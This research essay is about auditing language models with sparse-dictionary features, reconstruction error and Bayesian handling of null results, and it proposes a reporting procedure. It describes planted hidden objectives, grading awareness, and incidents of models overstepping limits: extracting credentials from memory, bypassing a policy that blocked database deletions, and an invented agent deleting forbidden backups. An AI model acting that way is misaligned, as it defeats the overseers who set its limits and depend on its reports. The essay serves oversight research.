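The textbook experiment included this method. It was slightly worse than fine-tuning at preserving the model's predictions, but it added more useful features, which were rarer in web text and less similar to those in the general dictionary. Two people rated features for mathematics and biology without knowing which dictionary they came from. They judged features learned from the error to be more specific to the subject than those of a small dictionary trained directly on the textbooks. One feature, for example, was active on the base cases of proofs by induction.

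In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) used a similar method to look for hidden objectives. They trained a shared dictionary on four chat models. To examine a fifth, they ran all five on the same text and fitted a linear map from the shared features to the fifth model's activations. Then they trained a second dictionary on the error of that map.

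To have a known answer, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to pursue hidden objectives. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's model of the planets, and to insert support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. They ranked features by how much more strongly each activated on transcripts with the objective than on matched transcripts without it.

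A feature for the hidden objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. On the Mistral versions, the best relevant feature had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary SAE and ranked 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between two models (here, the altered Mistral and a Llama model). Wu and Che did not train these alternatives for Qwen.

They also changed the activations along the six most relevant directions while the models wrote their answers. At the highest strength tested, the hidden behaviour disappeared. However, they warn that such strong changes can make answers generic, which could remove an advertisement for a dessert even if the directions didn't represent the objective.

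The second dictionary clearly recovered a known concept from an error. But the ordinary SAE had not missed the concept, because a feature ranked 12th would still be on a list of the top hundred. The experiment shows that the method can put the right feature at the top of the list, but not yet that it can find a feature when a search of an ordinary dictionary finds none.

The error in this method also differs from the usual one because it contains whatever the fifth model represents that cannot be predicted linearly from the features shared by the other four. The method is well suited to finding the planted objectives because those four models lacked them. Habits that all the models share, such as flattering users, would probably be in the shared features instead, so an investigator would have to search those too.

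Wu and Che also tried the method on Qwen2.5 without a planted objective. The error contained a group of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Changing the activations along these features' directions reduced the share of social-issue answers that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%, and had almost no effect on answers about subjects such as mathematics and recipes. The error therefore seems to have contained something that affected ordinary behaviour. But they had no known answer to check against, so the result doesn't show how many other influences the second dictionary missed.

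## How much a failed feature search proves

A feature search may find nothing either because the suspected mechanism is absent or because the search missed it. To judge which is more likely, an investigator needs to know how often the same search succeeds when the mechanism is present.

The following numbers are invented. An investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knowingly broke a rule. If it did not, the search wrongly reports that it did 10% of the time, and correctly finds nothing 90% of the time. If it did, the search detects this 80% of the time and misses it 20% of the time. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model knowingly broke the rule:

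(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 = 18%

On a badly reconstructed input, the search might detect the mechanism only 30% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 = 44%

The search finds no responsible feature in either case, but in the second this gives the investigator little reason to change their mind. The table gives the result for other detection rates, with the same starting probability and false-alarm rate.

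| Detection rate | Probability after a null result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 44% | 75% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 80% | 18% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% |

A search that detects the mechanism only 30% of the time can still provide strong evidence when it finds something. A method can therefore have a good record of discoveries even though its null results prove very little.

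### Measuring the detection rate

A search succeeds only if the dictionary has a feature for the mechanism, the feature gets onto the investigator's shortlist, and the investigator recognises what it represents. If the first has a probability of 60%, the second 80% given the first, and the third 70% given both, the search will detect about 34% of mechanisms. Even if the dictionary had a feature for every mechanism, the search would detect only 56%. Reconstruction error is relevant only to the first condition, and it is an imperfect guide even to that, because its size doesn't show which concepts are missing.

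The detection rate therefore has to come from tests where researchers know the answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one such test, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. The underlying cause of the misalignment was that the model tried to please reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns activations into written explanations, found this cause in 12% of runs without access to the training data. Agents with SAE tools essentially never did.

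Even if the agents with the NLA never gave a false alarm, one agent's failure to find the cause would lower a 50% suspicion only to 47%. A failure with the SAE tools would leave it at about 50%. However, these agents had to identify the cause of a general tendency, which is probably harder than checking whether one suspected mechanism was active in one transcript.

Lindsey and colleagues found reward-model bias features that were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, even when the bias was irrelevant. An investigator comparing a bad transcript with a harmless one from the same model would see the features in both and might well discard them.

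The way an investigator ranks features also affects the detection rate. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing a hundred features. They found more features that could change the behaviour when they ranked them by estimated contribution to bad answers than when they ranked them by how differently they activated in a misaligned and an aligned model.

Testing features only by amplifying them can also lead an investigator to reject a relevant one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour, often because the model refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, because the model then kept to ordinary methods. An investigator who tried only amplification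 might have concluded that the feature did not contribute to the behaviour.

### How developers report null results

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic considered what a failed search with their 2025 method could add to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They thought it would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance they had missed the problem.

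This is consistent with the calculation above. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts. If that were a detection rate of 25%, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, a null result would lower a 50% suspicion to 45%. The comparison is rough, because gaining insight into a prompt is not the same as detecting a particular danger. Dictionaries may have improved since 2025, but a null result from a newer one deserves more weight only if that dictionary detects problems more often.

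Anthropic has sometimes drawn stronger conclusions about single incidents. For example, it called Mythos Preview's overly broad database query an accident. It had some independent support for this, since a written explanation of the model's activations after the answer appeared included "I accidentally saw the answer".

Anthropic was more cautious about the model's search for credentials. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, but Anthropic wrote that neither the features nor the written explanations gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong. This is better wording for a null result because it leaves open whether the model knew.

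Anthropic does not give the reconstruction error on the relevant tokens in either case. It trained the dictionary on one middle layer of one version of the model and ran the analyses on several early versions. The dictionary may therefore have been trained on a slightly different version from the one that misbehaved, which could have increased the error.

The clearest example of a search that missed something real is in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted to know whether a version of the model was aware, during training on coding tasks, that its work would be graded. NLA explanations suggested that it often was, usually without saying so. Because these explanations can be wrong, the researchers checked them with simple probes. They compared activations on a short prompt about writing code with activations on variants of that prompt that mentioned training or grading.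 The probe scores were higher on the transcripts that the NLA had flagged.

The researchers then suppressed similar directions in the activations. The model became less likely to show certain habits, such as presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, and it earned less reward. So the activations contained information about grading that affected the model's behaviour. Yet Anthropic was unable to measure this awareness with SAEs. With no other tools, Anthropic could easily have concluded that the model was unaware of being graded.

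Anthropic suggests that either the dictionaries lacked the relevant features or its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. Reconstruction error could help distinguish these explanations. Each probe is a difference between activations, so it can be split into features and error in the same way as the refusal direction in Qwen. The dictionary missed the concept if most of the probe direction is in the error, but the interpretation is more likely to be at fault if most of it is in the features. Anthropic's account of the failed search does not include this split.

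In OpenAI's feature-attribution work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing found relevant features in both of their case studies, so they have no null result to report. They examined 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same provocative-language feature ranked first in both. They do not report the reconstruction error on these prompts.

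Their method does avoid part of the problem, because it ignores the encoder. It scores each feature direction d by how far the full activation a lies along it:

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here ā is the average activation, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer, which shows how small changes to the activation affect the answer's probability. The full activation includes the reconstruction error e, so a direction can score highly even if the encoder failed to activate its feature. A concept with no direction in the dictionary still has no score of its own. But the same gradient could be used to roughly estimate the error's total contribution, −g · e, with almost no extra computation.

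Wu and Che come closer to reporting what an investigator needs. They give the unexplained share of variance for each model they audit and treat a high value as a finding in itself. The features shared by the other models left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen. However, these figures are averages for whole models rather than measurements of a particular transcript.

More recently, Anthropic has relied mainly on NLAs. In its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that monitoring had flagged. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment concerns. Neither analysis includes a detection rate or a reconstruction error. These figures are still needed, because researchers also train NLAs to reconstruct activations,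 and the reconstruction can be inaccurate.

### A procedure for reporting a null result

An investigator should write down which mechanism the search is for before measuring anything. In one incident, when a policy stopped Claude Opus 5 from deleting rows in a production database, the model used a workaround. NLA explanations suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, although nobody had. A search for features of deliberate wrongdoing might correctly find nothing here, but it would be wrong to conclude that the deletion had no worrying cause.

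The investigator should also choose the decisive tokens in advance, then take the following steps.

1. Measure the reconstruction error on each token at every layer searched, because an average can hide a failure on the tokens that matter.
2. Compare the errors with those on matched tokens from harmless transcripts, to see whether the dictionary did worse than usual.
3. Calculate how much of the influence on the decisive output comes from error nodes, because the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. If there is no attribution graph for the dictionary, −g · e gives a rough alternative.
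4. Run the model again with the error removed, and then with only the error kept and the features set to their average values. This tests the model directly. If the behaviour survives without the error, the investigator should look again at the features. If it survives on the error alone, a list of active features cannot fully explain it.
5. Repeat the search on similar transcripts where the suspected mechanism is definitely present, mixed with others where it is absent. This control measures the detection and false-alarm rates, which the earlier steps can only suggest.
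6. Train a dense probe on the control transcripts and apply it to the incident. It may detect a concept that the features miss, as in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful intent.
7. Report the null result with all these figures. Readers who started with a different level of suspicion can then work out how far to change it.

### An invented incident

This incident and all its numbers are invented. A company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the system prompt forbids it to delete backups. A tool returns a 30,000-token list of files. The agent then deletes a folder of backups.

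The investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent knew the deletion broke the rule. A search at three layers finds no active features for rule-breaking, deception or concealment. This result may not be enough to report the deletion as an accident.

The investigator has chosen two decisive tokens, one in the folder's entry in the file list and one in the delete command, where the agent selected the folder. At the worst of the three layers, the dictionary leaves 46% of the activation unexplained on the file-list token, compared with a typical 44% in harmless transcripts. On the command token, it leaves 31% unexplained, compared with a typical 18%.

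The file-list token's error is therefore normal for its kind, but the dictionary reconstructs that kind of token poorly. The command token is more unusual, since only 2% of matched tokens have such a high error. This is only moderate evidence that something unusual happened there, because the investigator made six comparisons (two tokens at three layers). If these were independent, at least one would be this extreme by chance about 11% of the time.

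Error nodes account for 55% of the influence in the command's attribution graph, compared with 30% for harmless delete commands. To test whether the error matters in the model itself, the investigator restarts the agent from just before it names the folder, 100 times under each of several conditions. Anthropic used a similar approach for Mythos Preview, cutting real transcripts just before a destructive action and sampling new continuations.

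| Change at the two tokens | Runs in which the agent deletes the backups |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Error removed | 25 |
| Equally large change based on unrelated activations | 66 |
| Only the error kept | 38 |
| Features and error both set to average values | 4 |

Removing the reconstruction error prevents most of the deletions, while an unrelated change of the same size has little effect. The error alone also causes far more deletions than average activations do. The error therefore probably contains something specific that contributed to the deletion. This could be knowledge that the action was forbidden or a mistaken belief that the folder held temporary files.

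For the control, the investigator collects 40 transcripts with similar file lists in which testers told the agent to break a rule and hide it, and 40 in which the agent followed the rules. A colleague repeats the feature search on all 80 without knowing which are which. The search flags 12 of the 40 rule-breaking transcripts and 4 of the 40 others. At these rates, 30% and 10%, the null result lowers the suspicion from 50% to 44%.

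The same search detects rule-breaking in 32 of 40 short chats. If the investigator had used that rate, the answer would have been 18% instead of 44%. The 44% is also uncertain because it relies on only 40 positive examples. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, which would put the answer between 48% and 38%. Instructed rule-breaking may also be easier to detect than uninstructed rule-breaking, in which case even the 30% detection rate is too high.

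Finally, the investigator trains a dense probe on some of the control transcripts and tests it on the rest. It detects 85% of the rule-breaking cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the incident, it finds nothing. If the probe and the feature search make independent mistakes, the two null results together lower the suspicion to

(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 11%

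The probe alone would have lowered it to 14%, so the feature search adds very little. The investigator should report that the agent probably did not know it was breaking the rule, and that this conclusion depends mainly on the probe. The report should also state that something unidentified in the reconstruction error contributed to the deletion. A sensible next step is to train probes for other explanations, such as a belief that the user had approved the deletion.

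### The objection that error is always present

Every dictionary leaves some error on every realistic input. If any error triggered a warning, every null result would carry one, and nobody could use the warning to tell good searches from bad ones.

But the same measurements can also suggest that a search is reliable. Suppose that in another incident, the error is no higher than on harmless transcripts and the behaviour is just as common when the error is removed. The search also detects the mechanism in 38 of 40 control transcripts, with the same 10% false-alarm rate. A null result would then lower the investigator's suspicion from 50% to about 5%, which is good reason to trust the result even though the dictionary still has some error.

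The objection is more serious for agent transcripts. A literature search found no published detection rates for feature searches on real agent transcripts, so for now almost every null result would warrant a warning. The warning would then be less useful for comparing searches, but it would still be correct. If a certain kind of search detects the mechanism only 30% of the time, every null result from it should lower a 50% suspicion to 44%, not to 18%.

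A more practical difficulty is that few teams could prepare 80 control transcripts for every incident. A company could instead measure the detection rate once for each dictionary, mechanism and type of transcript, and repeat the test when the model or dictionary changes. For each new incident, it could then measure the reconstruction error, which takes little work, to check whether that rate still applies. If the error on the decisive tokens is much higher than in the control transcripts, the measured detection rate is probably too high for this incident.
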